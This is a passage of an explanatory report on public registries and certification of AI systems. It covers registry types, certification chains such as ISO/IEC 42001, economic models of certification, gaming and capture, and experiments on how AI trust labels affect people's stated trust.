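# Public registries of evaluated or certified AI systems and how developers and regulators respond to them

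## What a public registry of AI systems is and what a listing means

A public registry of AI systems is a list of AI systems, or of the bodies that assess them, kept by or for a public authority and at least partly open to the public. Each entry, or listing, names a system or organisation and gives it a status, such as approved, certified or suspended. Governments have long kept registries for drugs, chemicals and nuclear material, but those for AI are recent. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) traces the first significant one to a 2019 New York City mayoral order. China announced a national registry in 2021, and the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires one for systems it classes as high-risk.

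Lists with similar names can rest on quite different work, so a reader has to know what an entry means. There are five kinds:

1. A regulator has approved the system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale, and the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* is its list, admittedly incomplete, of authorised devices that use AI.
2. An outside body has certified the system or its maker. Certification is a statement by a body other than the developer that something meets stated criteria, and anyone can look up certificates of this sort in IAF CertSearch, a worldwide database that the accreditation industry runs rather than a government.
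3. An official body has tested the system and published the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this for face recognition software, and a European specification for remote identity checks cites its evaluations as an example of best practice, according to Biometric Update's *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*.
4. The developer or user has declared the system. New York City's agencies report the algorithmic tools they use, with each tool's purpose and the date it came into use; a statement of this kind is a self-declaration.
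5. An official body has recognised an assessor, meaning any outside person or organisation that tests, audits or certifies AI systems. The Dutch Accreditation Council has recognised the testing company DEKRA to assess certain biometric systems, as Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported; under laws such as California's SB 813 a US state does the recognising, and the assessor is an "independent verification organisation".

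Some registry entries are part declaration and part approval. Under China's filing procedure (*beian*), for example, the provider of a public-facing AI service submits a self-assessment, which the internet regulator reviews and records.

### The chain behind an entry

Before a system is listed, somebody has to write the criteria, test the system against them and decide that it passed. Somebody then has to publish the result, keep it current and, if necessary, remove it. This work can involve many parties, as it does for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on how organisations should manage AI.

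The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. ISO does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with one, so the common phrase "ISO-certified" is a misnomer. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which audits the company and decides whether to certify it. A national accreditation body in turn accredits the certification body, which means officially recognising that it is competent and independent enough to assess others. A companion standard from ISO (2025), ISO/IEC 42006, sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management. These are useful because the skill of AI assessors cannot yet be taken for granted. According to Wired-Gov's September 2025 summary of the UK government's roadmap for the AI assurance industry, the quality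 of what companies supply is unclear.

Publishing a certificate is a separate step from issuing it. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* directs anyone who wants to check a certificate to the IAF CertSearch database, the certifier or the accreditation body. But DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, does not require certifiers to use CertSearch. Its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns them that posting a client's data there without written consent would be inadmissible. DAkkS regards ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the particularly sensitive programmes. A German company with a valid certificate may therefore not appear on any public list.

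According to IAF CertSearch's *Certification Status*, suspended, cancelled, withdrawn and expired certificates stay visible to the public alongside active ones, which is more useful to a buyer than deleting them without notice. The reason an entry ended can be harder to find. ANAB, a US accreditation body, publishes a record of certifiers whose accreditation has ended, with dates and reasons, but the only reason given for several entries from 2026 is "Voluntary". That could cover both a firm that left the business and one that left to avoid trouble. AI entries are also hard to keep current because the software changes after the assessment. US regulators evaluate a medical device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

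The parties along the chain also overlap. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the group that drafted EN 18286, a European standard for quality management under the AI Act, included AI providers, certification bodies, regulators, academics and civil society. These people know the subject, but some also have money at stake, because following the standard gives a company a presumption of conformity with the Act, according to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). BSI, the British Standards Institution, led the drafting and also sells assessments. In Germany, the TÜV AI.Lab, a member of the TÜV family of testing organisations, writes the test catalogues for a certification programme that the TÜV companies developed together, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*.

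The party under assessment commonly chooses and pays the assessor, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) includes an application fee that BSI collects up front and keeps even if the application fails. That weakens any incentive to pass a client in order to get paid, but it does less to address the concern that a certifier known for being strict will lose future clients.

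### Procedures, risks and performance

On 14 October 2026, BSI launched three AI assessment schemes alongside its existing ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The four assess different things, though a buyer could easily mistake them for variations on one product.

ISO (2023) presents ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to manage AI across a company, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The auditor examines whether the company has policies and objectives for AI, follows them, checks the results and corrects problems. A company could be certified and still sell a chatbot that gets many answers wrong, provided it had a working procedure for dealing with errors.

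The scheme in BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* covers only a single product, model or module. The assessor evaluates how well its maker identifies and controls the risks, using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894. Successful applicants receive a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Good risk management should reduce failures, but certifying it does not measure how often they occur.

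BSI's scheme for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, includes measuring performance. BSI tests a finished application for things like correct answers, factual consistency and toxic output, then gives the customer an evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement. The test includes the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails, so a good result for one company's chatbot is weak evidence about another's, even if both run on the same underlying model.

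BSI's remaining scheme is a conformity assessment, in which a developer or an outside body shows before sale that a product meets legal requirements. It covers the biometric systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, including those for remote identification and emotion recognition. The assessor reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model and its datasets. A pass does not yet lead to a certificate under the Act, because only a "notified body", an assessor designated by a national authority, can issue one. BSI is still working towards designation and so far has a temporary accreditation from the Dutch council, which BSI (2026) announced in March. Until it is designated, the service is a pilot that helps companies prepare.

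BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* offers "Accredited CE certification for high-risk biometric AI systems" (CE is the mark of conformity for goods sold in the EU). A hurried buyer could miss the notice that BSI is not yet operating as a notified body, because it is on BSI's fee schedule. This need not cause much harm yet, as the EU has moved the legal deadline for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

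Biometric Update suggests that companies ask what a certificate's assessor examined, against which requirements, who the assessor was, and what others will recognise the certificate for. The TÜV organisations make a similar distinction in the programme they will open in 2027, which offers separate certificates for a basic quality check, an assessment of risks in use, and tests of selected properties, according to mobiFlip's *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*. International guidance on how to build schemes for AI systems themselves is less advanced. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) was a draft open for public comment until 3 November. For now, the best-established AI certificate is the one least directly related to how any system behaves.

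### Five routes from a listing to behaviour

A developer might act differently because of a registry for five reasons, and they vary a good deal in force.

The mildest effect a listing can have is that buyers prefer the listed product. Buyers cannot see inside an AI system, so a credible outside check should have some value to them. BSI cites a FocalData survey in which 67 percent of business leaders would trust AI tools more after external validation, and in a survey for the TÜV organisations, 73 percent of Germans called voluntary certificates and seals from independent bodies important. Both figures come from sellers of certificates, and they measure what people say they value, not whether they pay more for listed products or even look at the list.

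A single government instruction can affect many public contracts. In October 2025, Dubai's finance department urged government bodies to give AI contracts only to companies with the Dubai AI Seal, according to The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals* (2025). The seal is free, and each one has a serial number that anyone can check online. Its six tiers reflect a company's economic contribution to the emirate's AI sector, according to the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Dubai AI Seal* (2025). The criteria in Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers* include a company's activities, AI staff, projects and partnerships, but not a test of whether its products are accurate or safe. The seal may well keep out firms that only pretend to use AI, which is one of its stated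 aims. Its tiers encourage companies to hire and build in Dubai but add no incentive to make their software safer.

Legal liability is a third reason. McKernon and colleagues compare AI registration to company registration, which requires a firm to name an agent who can accept legal papers and so makes the firm easy to sue. They also expect large customers to demand contractual guarantees of registration, so a developer who gave a false guarantee would be in breach of contract. A listing might also protect developers if courts or legislators came to treat a certificate as evidence of reasonable care.

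A registry affects developers most directly when the law requires approval or a certificate before a product can be sold. Developers must then meet the criteria or stay out of the market, whatever buyers think of the list. The requirement also gives them their strongest motive to redesign or relabel a product so that it no longer applies.

Regulators can also use a registry to find out who is building which AI systems and whom to contact when one fails. This information is useful to them even if no buyer consults the registry.

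### The case for registering models

The best-known proposals for a registry of advanced AI models aim mainly to inform regulators. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They wanted developers of models near or above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to give a secure government office confidential descriptions of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful. Developers who filed inadequate or deceptive information would face de-registration at a minimum. Hadfield and her colleagues also expected well-meaning developers to comply with such a light rule, so regulators would have reason to look more closely at any who evaded it.

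McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, turned this into a detailed design a year later. Developers would register before public deployment and confirm or correct their entries twice a year. They say the registry would help government monitor capabilities and risks, find the models that a rule applies to, develop new rules, and build its own expertise. They reject licensing and mandatory safety standards for the registry because they consider safety evaluation still too immature to enforce with confidence. Developers who didn't comply would be fined, but the main pressure would come from customers, who would have to verify that the models they use are registered, much as US pharmacies must check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. The government would keep a searchable public database for these checks, and developers could display a logo or "stamp of approval".

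A registry without safety standards would approve only a developer's paperwork, but someone who saw its stamp on a chatbot could hardly be expected to know that. McKernon and colleagues compare the stamp to the padlock in a web browser. The comparison also illustrates this problem, though they may not have intended it to, because a fraudulent website can have a padlock too.

They acknowledge other difficulties. A registry could leak trade secrets or hazardous techniques, it could burden small developers, and developers have reason to avoid it because it takes time and may invite further regulation. They say the registry is no "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but that is hard to reconcile with their list of what it could later support, which includes licensing, restricted access to powerful models and mandatory off-switches. A developer who reads that list may stay away without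 any bad intent, which weakens the sorting argument of 2023.

*Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a public league table. Official "AI offices" would define standard measures for each use of AI, run automated tests on data that developers had not seen, and post the results in an open register. In the paper's hypothetical example, a reader who compares two hiring systems can see signs that one discriminates by race directly and the other through postcodes. Such a register would influence buyers as well as regulators, and it would give developers a reason to seek better scores. Developers could respond by building better systems or by gaming, which means improving the measured result, or escaping the duty to be listed, without improving what the list is meant to measure.

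### Capture and leverage

If using an unregistered model is illegal, then de-registering a model takes it off the market. A registry on the 2023 plan would involve no licence, yet whoever controlled its entries would have much of the power of a licensing authority. That power could be misused through capture, in which an interested party controls the registry's criteria or decisions to serve itself. A large developer might, for instance, steer the criteria towards tests that only large developers can afford. It could also be misused as leverage, in which someone uses a listing decision, or the threat of one, to obtain something unrelated to what the listing certifies. For example, an official might hold up an approval until the company drops a lawsuit. McKernon and colleagues would keep the registry inside government with minimal outsourcing, partly because outsourced oversight has led to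 conflicts of interest in other industries. This gives some protection against capture by private assessors but none against leverage, because the officials who might be tempted to trade on listing decisions would still make them.

Does the prospect of being listed in a registry lead developers to make safer systems, or mainly to game the list? Do those who control or influence the list use it to gain something other than safety?

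## Theory: when a public certificate improves products and when it misleads

Economists studied these questions in other markets long before anyone proposed an AI registry. Their models are simple enough that a reader can trace each result to the assumption that produces it, and so see where the result might fail for AI.

### Hidden quality

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars as its main example. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find the offer too low and withdraw, so average quality drops and the price falls again. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called this article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

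The same reasoning applies when a seller can make a product safe at a cost. Suppose buyers would pay 20 for an AI system they knew to be safe and 10 for one they knew to be unsafe, and safety costs the developer an extra 6. Making the system safe is worth 4 more than it costs. But buyers who cannot tell the difference pay the same for both, so a developer who spends the 6 gets nothing back. No developer makes its system safe, buyers learn to expect this, and the price settles at 10. A free and perfectly accurate certificate would solve the problem, because a certified system would sell for 10 more and cost only 6 more to make.

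Buyers can also rely on brands, warranties and their own experience. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic literature, explains that these often fall short because a buyer may not be able to trace a product's failure to a defect. An employer whose hiring software rejects good applicants, for instance, never sees how they would have done in the job. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of hidden quality in AI. Outsiders can detect bias if someone collects enough of a system's decisions, but they can learn how thoroughly a developer tested the system before release only from an insider. A laboratory that receives only the finished product can therefore certify only some kinds of safety.

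Real assessors also make mistakes. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and an assessor passes 95 percent of the safe ones and 20 percent of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe systems, 95 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones pass, so a system with a pass has an 83 percent chance of being safe (95 out of 115), up from 50 percent before the assessment. This chance depends on how many systems are safe to begin with. If only a tenth were safe, a pass from the same assessor would mean a 35 percent chance.

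These mistakes also reduce the reward for safety. At the prices above, buyers would pay about 18.3 for a system that passed and 10.6 for one that failed. Making a system safe raises its chance of passing by 75 percentage points, so it raises the developer's expected price by three quarters of the difference, or about 5.8. This no longer covers the cost of 6, so a certificate can be quite informative for buyers and still give developers too little reason to improve.

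### Preparing for the test

A developer may also be able to pass without making the system safe. Suppose real compliance costs 6, preparing only for the test costs 2, and either one gets the system listed. If someone later discovers that the system does not comply, the developer loses 10 in fines and lost customers. Preparing only for the test then costs 2 + 10*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of discovery, so real compliance is cheaper only if *p* is above 40 percent. If *p* were only 10 percent, the loss would have to exceed 40 for real compliance to be cheaper.

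The listing's value doesn't affect this choice, since both options earn the listing, but it does affect who applies. If a listing is worth only 5, a scrupulous developer who would never game the test loses 1 by applying, while a less scrupulous one gains if the chance of discovery is below 30 percent. A low-value listing with weak checks could therefore drive away the developers it was meant to reward.

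A registry might make violations more likely to be discovered even if no buyer reads it. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models a company that must remove certain people's data from a trained AI model, which makes the AI model perform somewhat worse. The company weighs that loss against the expected fine and the cost of having to redo the removal properly, while an auditor decides how thoroughly to check. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. The paper assumes that the auditor knows the AI model's technical characteristics and suggests registries under the EU's AI Act as a possible source of that information. A registry would need to contain more than names and dates to provide it.

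Developers can also respond to a test by moving effort away from whatever it leaves out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Its main results assume that the burden of work depends on total effort, so doing more of one task makes additional work on the others more burdensome. A stronger reward for the measured task then draws effort away from the rest. The leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics said would lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Under some conditions, the best contract pays a fixed wage regardless of the scores.

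If this applies to AI, a registry that publishes accuracy scores should raise accuracy, possibly at the expense of security or of performance for unusual users. But the central assumption, that tasks compete for attention, may not hold. Better training data might improve both accuracy and fairness, in which case rewarding one would help the other. Where tasks do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured and the poorly measured work to different people, or restricting the activities that compete for attention. A regulator could similarly publish scores for what it can measure and set minimum requirements for the rest, although it would still need some way to check that developers met them.

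### What a certifier chooses to reveal

Certifiers have interests of their own, although the discussion so far has treated them as neutral. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a single profit-seeking certifier that can discover a product's quality and choose how much to disclose about it. In some markets, this certifier earns the most by revealing only whether the product exceeds a minimum standard.

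Suppose the value of products to buyers is spread evenly from 0 to 20, and each seller knows the value of its own product. A certifier announces that it will certify everything above the bare minimum. Buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless and pay 10, the average value, for a certified one. Every seller is then willing to pay a fee of nearly 10, so the certifier collects almost the whole value of the market while telling buyers nothing useful. If it published exact grades, sellers of poor products would no longer pay that fee.

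This result rests on the assumptions that buyers are pessimistic about uncertified products, that the certifier can commit to its rule, that there is only one certifier, and that product quality is fixed. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that if producers choose their quality, the certifier has to reveal something or nobody will invest in it. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* (Albano and Lizzeri, 1997) models that case. According to Dranove and Jin's summary of the later published version, producers still invest less than they would if buyers had all the information for free.

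A government office that runs a registry usually does not aim to maximise profit, so Lizzeri's argument applies better to a private certifier with exclusive official recognition. That certifier might prefer a low pass mark so that nearly every developer pays to be certified.

### Choosing an assessor

When there are several certifiers, the seller can pick one. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) assumes that certifiers differ in how much they care about the seller's interests relative to the users'. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more users or lets the seller charge more. Sellers with attractive products have less need to persuade users, so they choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole) found that, as the model predicts,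 better standards tended to go to standards bodies that were friendlier to their sponsors.

Using a lenient assessor therefore doesn't prove that a product is bad, but the model assumes that users know how lenient each certifier is. A registry that recognises a dozen assessors and displays all their certificates with the same green tick would hide this information, and developers would have little reason to pay for a strict assessor. Displaying the assessor's name would help specialists but probably not many other buyers.

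Sellers can also ask several assessors and publish only the best result. Suppose developers can each try three assessors like the earlier one, which passes 95 percent of safe systems and 20 percent of unsafe ones, and publish one pass if they get any. If the assessors' mistakes are independent, nearly all safe systems get at least one pass. An unsafe system has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, chance of failing all three times, so 49 percent of unsafe systems also get a pass. A system with a published pass now has a 67 percent chance of being safe, down from 83 percent, even though each assessor is as honest and accurate as before. The developer's average reward for making a system safe falls from about 5.8 to 3.4.

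The same tests would be very informative if developers had to publish every result. A system with three passes would have a 99 percent chance of being safe, and one with a single pass and two failures less than 2 percent. When developers can hide the failures, these two systems look the same. (Independence matters here. If the three assessors ran the same test and made the same mistakes, there would be little to gain from shopping around.)

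Skreta and Veldkamp made this argument about credit ratings in 2009. As Dranove and Jin summarise it, shopping and selective disclosure can bias the published ratings even if each agency's own estimate is unbiased. The damage is greatest when investors don't account for this selection. In the example, a buyer who knows that developers shop around can correct the 83 percent to 67 percent, while one who doesn't will pay too much for an unsafe system.

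*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010 working paper, published as an article in 2012) adds rating agencies that may lie. An investment is good or bad with equal probability, and the agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The agency proposes a rating to the issuer, which pays only if it wants the rating published. An agency that rates an investment highly loses some of its reputation if the investment later defaults. Some investors understand these incentives, and others take ratings at face value.

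In this model, agencies inflate ratings when more investors are trusting, when they have less reputation to lose, and when the issuer is an important client. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so an assessor specialising in those models would depend on a few large clients. Two agencies can also be worse than one, because the issuer gets a second chance at a good rating. Lizzeri's result differs because it assumes that certifiers commit to a disclosure rule and buyers draw the right conclusions from it, while Bolton and colleagues assume that agencies make no commitment and some investors are naive. Whether more assessors would help an AI registry depends a good deal on whether buyers can see the results that developers turned down.

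Bolton and colleagues analyse three remedies. Paying the agency before it issues a rating removes its motive to inflate, but issuers can still shop for favourable ratings unless every rating they solicit is automatically published. Up-front fees could also make an agency careless, since it is paid regardless, so they recommend that regulators oversee its methods.

### Pass/fail or grades

Grades are generally more useful than a simple pass when a list is compulsory. On a voluntary list, however, developers can choose not to appear. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows that even a certifier who only wants to inform the public should sometimes withhold information, because more firms apply when grades are less precise.

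Suppose each firm knows its own quality, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Applying to the registry has a fixed cost of 0.4 in the same units. If the registry publishes exact scores, only firms above 0.8, the top fifth, apply. A firm at 0.8 keeps 0.4 after the application cost, and it would also get 0.4 if it stayed unlisted, because firms below 0.8 average 0.4. If the registry publishes only whether a firm passed a mark of 0.5, listed firms average 0.75 and unlisted firms 0.25. The difference of 0.5 is more than the application cost, so the whole top half applies. Buyers' average squared error about quality is 0.043 under exact scores and 0.021 under pass/fail.

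A mixed scheme that publishes exact scores above 0.8 and a plain "pass" between 0.4 and 0.8 does better still, with an error of only 0.011. Exact scores beat a pass/fail list when applying costs less than about 0.31, because enough firms still take part.

Existing labels fit the argument. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels from OECD countries. Only 5 of these had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 mandatory labels did. They caution that governments may be more willing to require labels for things that are easy to measure.

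Their model holds each product's quality fixed, which seriously limits how well it applies to a registry meant to change behaviour. A pass mark gives a developer just below it a strong reason to improve, but no reason to go beyond it. Grades reward both improvement and gaming at every level. A regulator who wants wide participation might start with pass/fail and change to grades once listing is compulsory.

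### What absence means

A missing entry can be as informative as a listing. Suppose three developers have systems of quality 90, 60 and 30, and buyers know these figures but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, buyers expect 60 from each. The developer with 90 publishes to get full credit. Buyers now expect 45 from the other two, so the developer with 60 publishes too, and buyers can infer that the last developer has 30. Economists call this "unraveling". If it always happened, governments would not need to require disclosure.

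Absence from a registry often fails to expose the worst developer. If publishing costs 20, the developer with quality 90 still publishes because it gains 30, but the one with quality 60 would gain only 15 and stays silent. The missing developers then have an average quality of 45, and absence no longer identifies the worst. Dranove and Jin list other conditions for that inference, several of which are doubtful for AI. Quality has to lie on a single scale, sellers have to know their own quality, and buyers have to notice who is missing and draw the right conclusion. A developer may be missing from a bias register only because it never tested its system for bias.

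The chance that an unlisted system is safe depends heavily on how many developers seek assessment. If every developer in the earlier example goes to one assessor and publishes any pass, that chance is only 6 percent. It rises to 37 percent if half of them never apply, for reasons unrelated to safety. Some unlisted systems may also have passed an assessment, as can happen with the German certificates whose holders have not agreed to publication.

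A registry can make missing findings easier to interpret by recording that an assessment took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses agreements under which outside evaluators examine an AI developer from within. One possible clause would let the developer block publication of the findings but still require the assessment's purpose and dates to be made public. Readers would then have reason to ask why the findings were unpublished. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) study a similar problem in which sellers may try a demanding certifier first and then an easier one if the market cannot see failed applications. According to Harbaugh and Rasmusen, revealing failures can be important when sellers are unsure of their own quality, as AI developers must often be.

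Compulsory disclosure can discourage testing. Dranove and Jin cite models in which sellers who must publish everything they find choose to investigate less. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. A law requiring AI developers to register their test results could have the same effect unless it also specifies which tests they must run.

### Capture and the value of a listing

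George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they can use it to keep competitors out. Each established firm gains enough to have reason to lobby, while the losses are spread across so many customers that each hardly notices. Politicians supply the rules in return for votes and money. If an AI registry required a $1 million test, it would cost a developer with a million customers $1 per customer, and one with ten thousand customers $100 per customer. The larger developer might well support the requirement even if the test did nothing for safety.

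The same imbalance can also prevent rules. Dranove and Jin cite a 1982 argument by Wilson that mandatory disclosure laws are hard to pass because the benefits are spread over millions of consumers while a few motivated sellers bear the costs. So industry influence might produce either a costly registry that shuts out newcomers or a weak one that requires little of anyone. Good tests can be expensive, so an expensive criterion isn't evidence of capture by itself. It is more suspicious if the criterion doesn't predict failures and its supporters are the firms that can most easily afford it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that the board of an AI audit regulator include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

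A listing can also shift bargaining power. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models AI agents that use online platforms on behalf of their owners. Certification in this model is partly a safety check, but it also gives an agent a protected right of access to the platform, which remains free to exclude uncertified agents.

Most of the models above assume that the certifier is motivated by things like fees, reputation and a wish to inform buyers. They don't include an official who withholds a listing to win an unrelated dispute. Stigler's theory comes closest, because it treats public decisions as something politicians can trade. Extending it to this case, if a listing is worth 50 to a developer, an official who can refuse it without giving a reason can demand concessions worth nearly 50. Wide discretion would make this easier. A right of appeal would make it harder, but only if the appeal is quick,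 because a developer who must wait two years for a ruling may prefer to give in.

### Where AI differs

In most of these models, a product stays the same after certification, but developers update AI systems often. Suppose each monthly update has a 3 percent chance of making a safe system unsafe, and no update makes an unsafe one safe. The 83 percent chance that a listed system is safe then falls to about 57 percent after a year. Cihon and colleagues recommend continuous reassessment and advise certifiers to emphasise things that last longer, such as training for developers. That is sensible, but a certificate based on such things, like one for ISO/IEC 42001, does not cover how the system behaves.

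The penalty for gaming is a weaker deterrent when harm appears late. In the compliance example, if the delay makes the developer treat a future loss of 10 as a loss of 5 today, the chance of discovery needed to deter gaming rises from 40 to 80 percent. If the developer treats it as a loss of less than 4, the developer gains from gaming even when discovery is certain. Delay also protects bad assessors, because their reputations suffer only after the harm appears.

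*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models users who choose between an AI agent that seeks their approval and one that tries to minimise harm, audits itself and keeps a shared record of harm done. Users learn from one another's experience, and under some conditions the second agent takes over the market. Users then no longer switch back, so if the agent's audit measures the wrong values, or if harms appear only after everyone has adopted it, the damage persists. The model has no public registry or outside certifier, but a good early record on a registry could plausibly keep users with a harmful product in the same way.

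The buyer of an AI system may not be the person it harms, as when an employer buys hiring software that is biased against the applicants it rejects. Even a perfect certificate would do little if the employer does not care about the applicants and faces no legal claim from them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a more favourable case, in which companies that build on an AI model bear some of the cost when it is unsafe. These companies will pay more for access to a safer model, so its provider has a reason to invest in safety, and competition among the companies generally increases that investment. The paper's model assumes that the companies are alike, and its main mechanism depends on the cost reaching them, whether through lost customers, liability or repairs.

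*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification of AI but acknowledges that it may change nothing if buyers do not care enough. It says regulation and market conditions have to make the label matter. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a case in which the market might do this without regulation, because people who deal with someone else's AI agent could refuse any agent that lacks a suitable certificate. The people at risk would then make the choice themselves, which job applicants and pedestrians can rarely do.

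### Predictions

Taken together, the models suggest several patterns that evidence could confirm or contradict.

1. Buyers should respond to a listing more when an unsafe product would cost them something. If buyers who face no loss respond just as strongly, prestige or habit may explain the effect better than safety does.
2. Assessors should report more failures when the assessed company neither chooses nor pays them. Researchers tested an arrangement of this kind with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.
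3. Where developers can hide failures, published results should look better than results from outside tests of the same systems. The gap should shrink if a registry records every attempt.
4. Scores on a published test should rise faster than scores on a new test of the same ability. If both rise together, developers have probably made real improvements.
5. Under pass/fail listing, many products should sit just above the pass mark, and developers should rarely pay to go much further.
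6. When listing is voluntary, exact grades should drive away more middling developers than a simple pass does.
7. If large developers have captured the criteria, compliance should become more expensive for small rivals without the tests becoming any better at predicting harm.
8. If officials use listings as leverage, refusals and delays should follow unrelated disputes more closely than they follow test results, especially where a product cannot legally go on sale without the listing.

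## Controlled experiments on labels and on who pays the auditor

Theory predicts that buyers will respond most to a listing when they could lose something from an unsafe product, and that assessors will report more failures when the assessed company neither chooses nor pays them. Experiments can test both predictions. Researchers have shown people AI systems with and without labels, and economists in India changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. None of these studies used an official AI registry. The labels were private or invented, and the factory audits did not involve AI.

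### Labels and stated trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland whose ages and genders matched the census. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss non-profit foundation developed and which requires an outside audit, and rated the same AI again as if it had the label.

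For the high-stakes uses, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness to use from 53 to 61. For the low-stakes uses, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76. These effects are small to medium relative to how much people's answers varied (Hedges' *g* between 0.27 and 0.51). They may be overestimates, because no comparison group rated the AI twice without a label, and people who have just read about a label can guess why a researcher is asking the same question again.

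Random assignment avoids much of this problem. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that used it. In the first, 128 volunteers, most of them living in Germany, imagined applying to a company that screens job applications with AI. Those who saw a label for trustworthy AI scored 1.1 points higher on a 7-point scale of intention to use such systems. In the second, with 232 people, the label added 2.2 points, and a version that listed seven requirements from European guidelines added 2.5. In the third, with 846 participants who roughly matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, the difference was only about 0.6 points (4.0 against 3.4).

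The third experiment is probably the best guide to the size of the effect, since the first two samples came from social media and direct messages. In the second experiment, the longer label increased trust more than the plain one, although a list of requirements is no evidence that anyone tested for them properly.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in an AI system, but that trust did increase among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. This may partly explain why their results differ from those of de Almeida and colleagues, who gave participants some reason to trust the issuer by telling them that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after experts checked the system.

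When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award such a label, 49 percent of answers were the government, 37 percent a non-governmental organisation and 5 percent a company. An official registry might therefore start with an advantage over a commercial certificate, at least in a country where people trust the government.

The evidence is also mixed on whether labels have a larger effect when the stakes are higher. In the Swiss survey, the label had a larger effect on high-stakes uses, as theory predicts, but ratings for low-stakes uses were already high and had less room to rise. De Almeida and colleagues randomly assigned people to high-stakes systems, which screened job or university applications, or low-stakes ones, which recommended music or television series. Participants agreed that the high-stakes systems mattered more to them, yet the label had about the same effect on both.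 This suggests that people treat a label as a general sign of quality. But the result is weak evidence against the prediction, because no participant risked losing a job or a university place.

### What people think a label covers

Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about the label's four headings. Eleven found that "security" covered what they had expected, nine found this for "data protection", and eight for "reliability". Only two found it for "fair user interaction", which includes equal treatment of users and a ban on price discrimination based on their data. In the larger survey, just 55 percent agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

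Some interviewees noticed that the label did not show how often an AI is right, and worried that it could encourage blind trust. Their worry applies equally to a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. Wischnewski and colleagues found that the seals participants wanted most, those showing that the AI system had been verified, were also the ones they understood least.

Professionals can misread labels too. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, an interview study rather than an experiment, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people, mostly software developers and others who work with AI, colour-coded labels for two image-recognition models. The labels were modelled on the EU's energy labels. One interviewee thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely hallucinates, when it referred to resistance to deliberately altered inputs. Others could not tell how the separate scores produced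 the overall grade.

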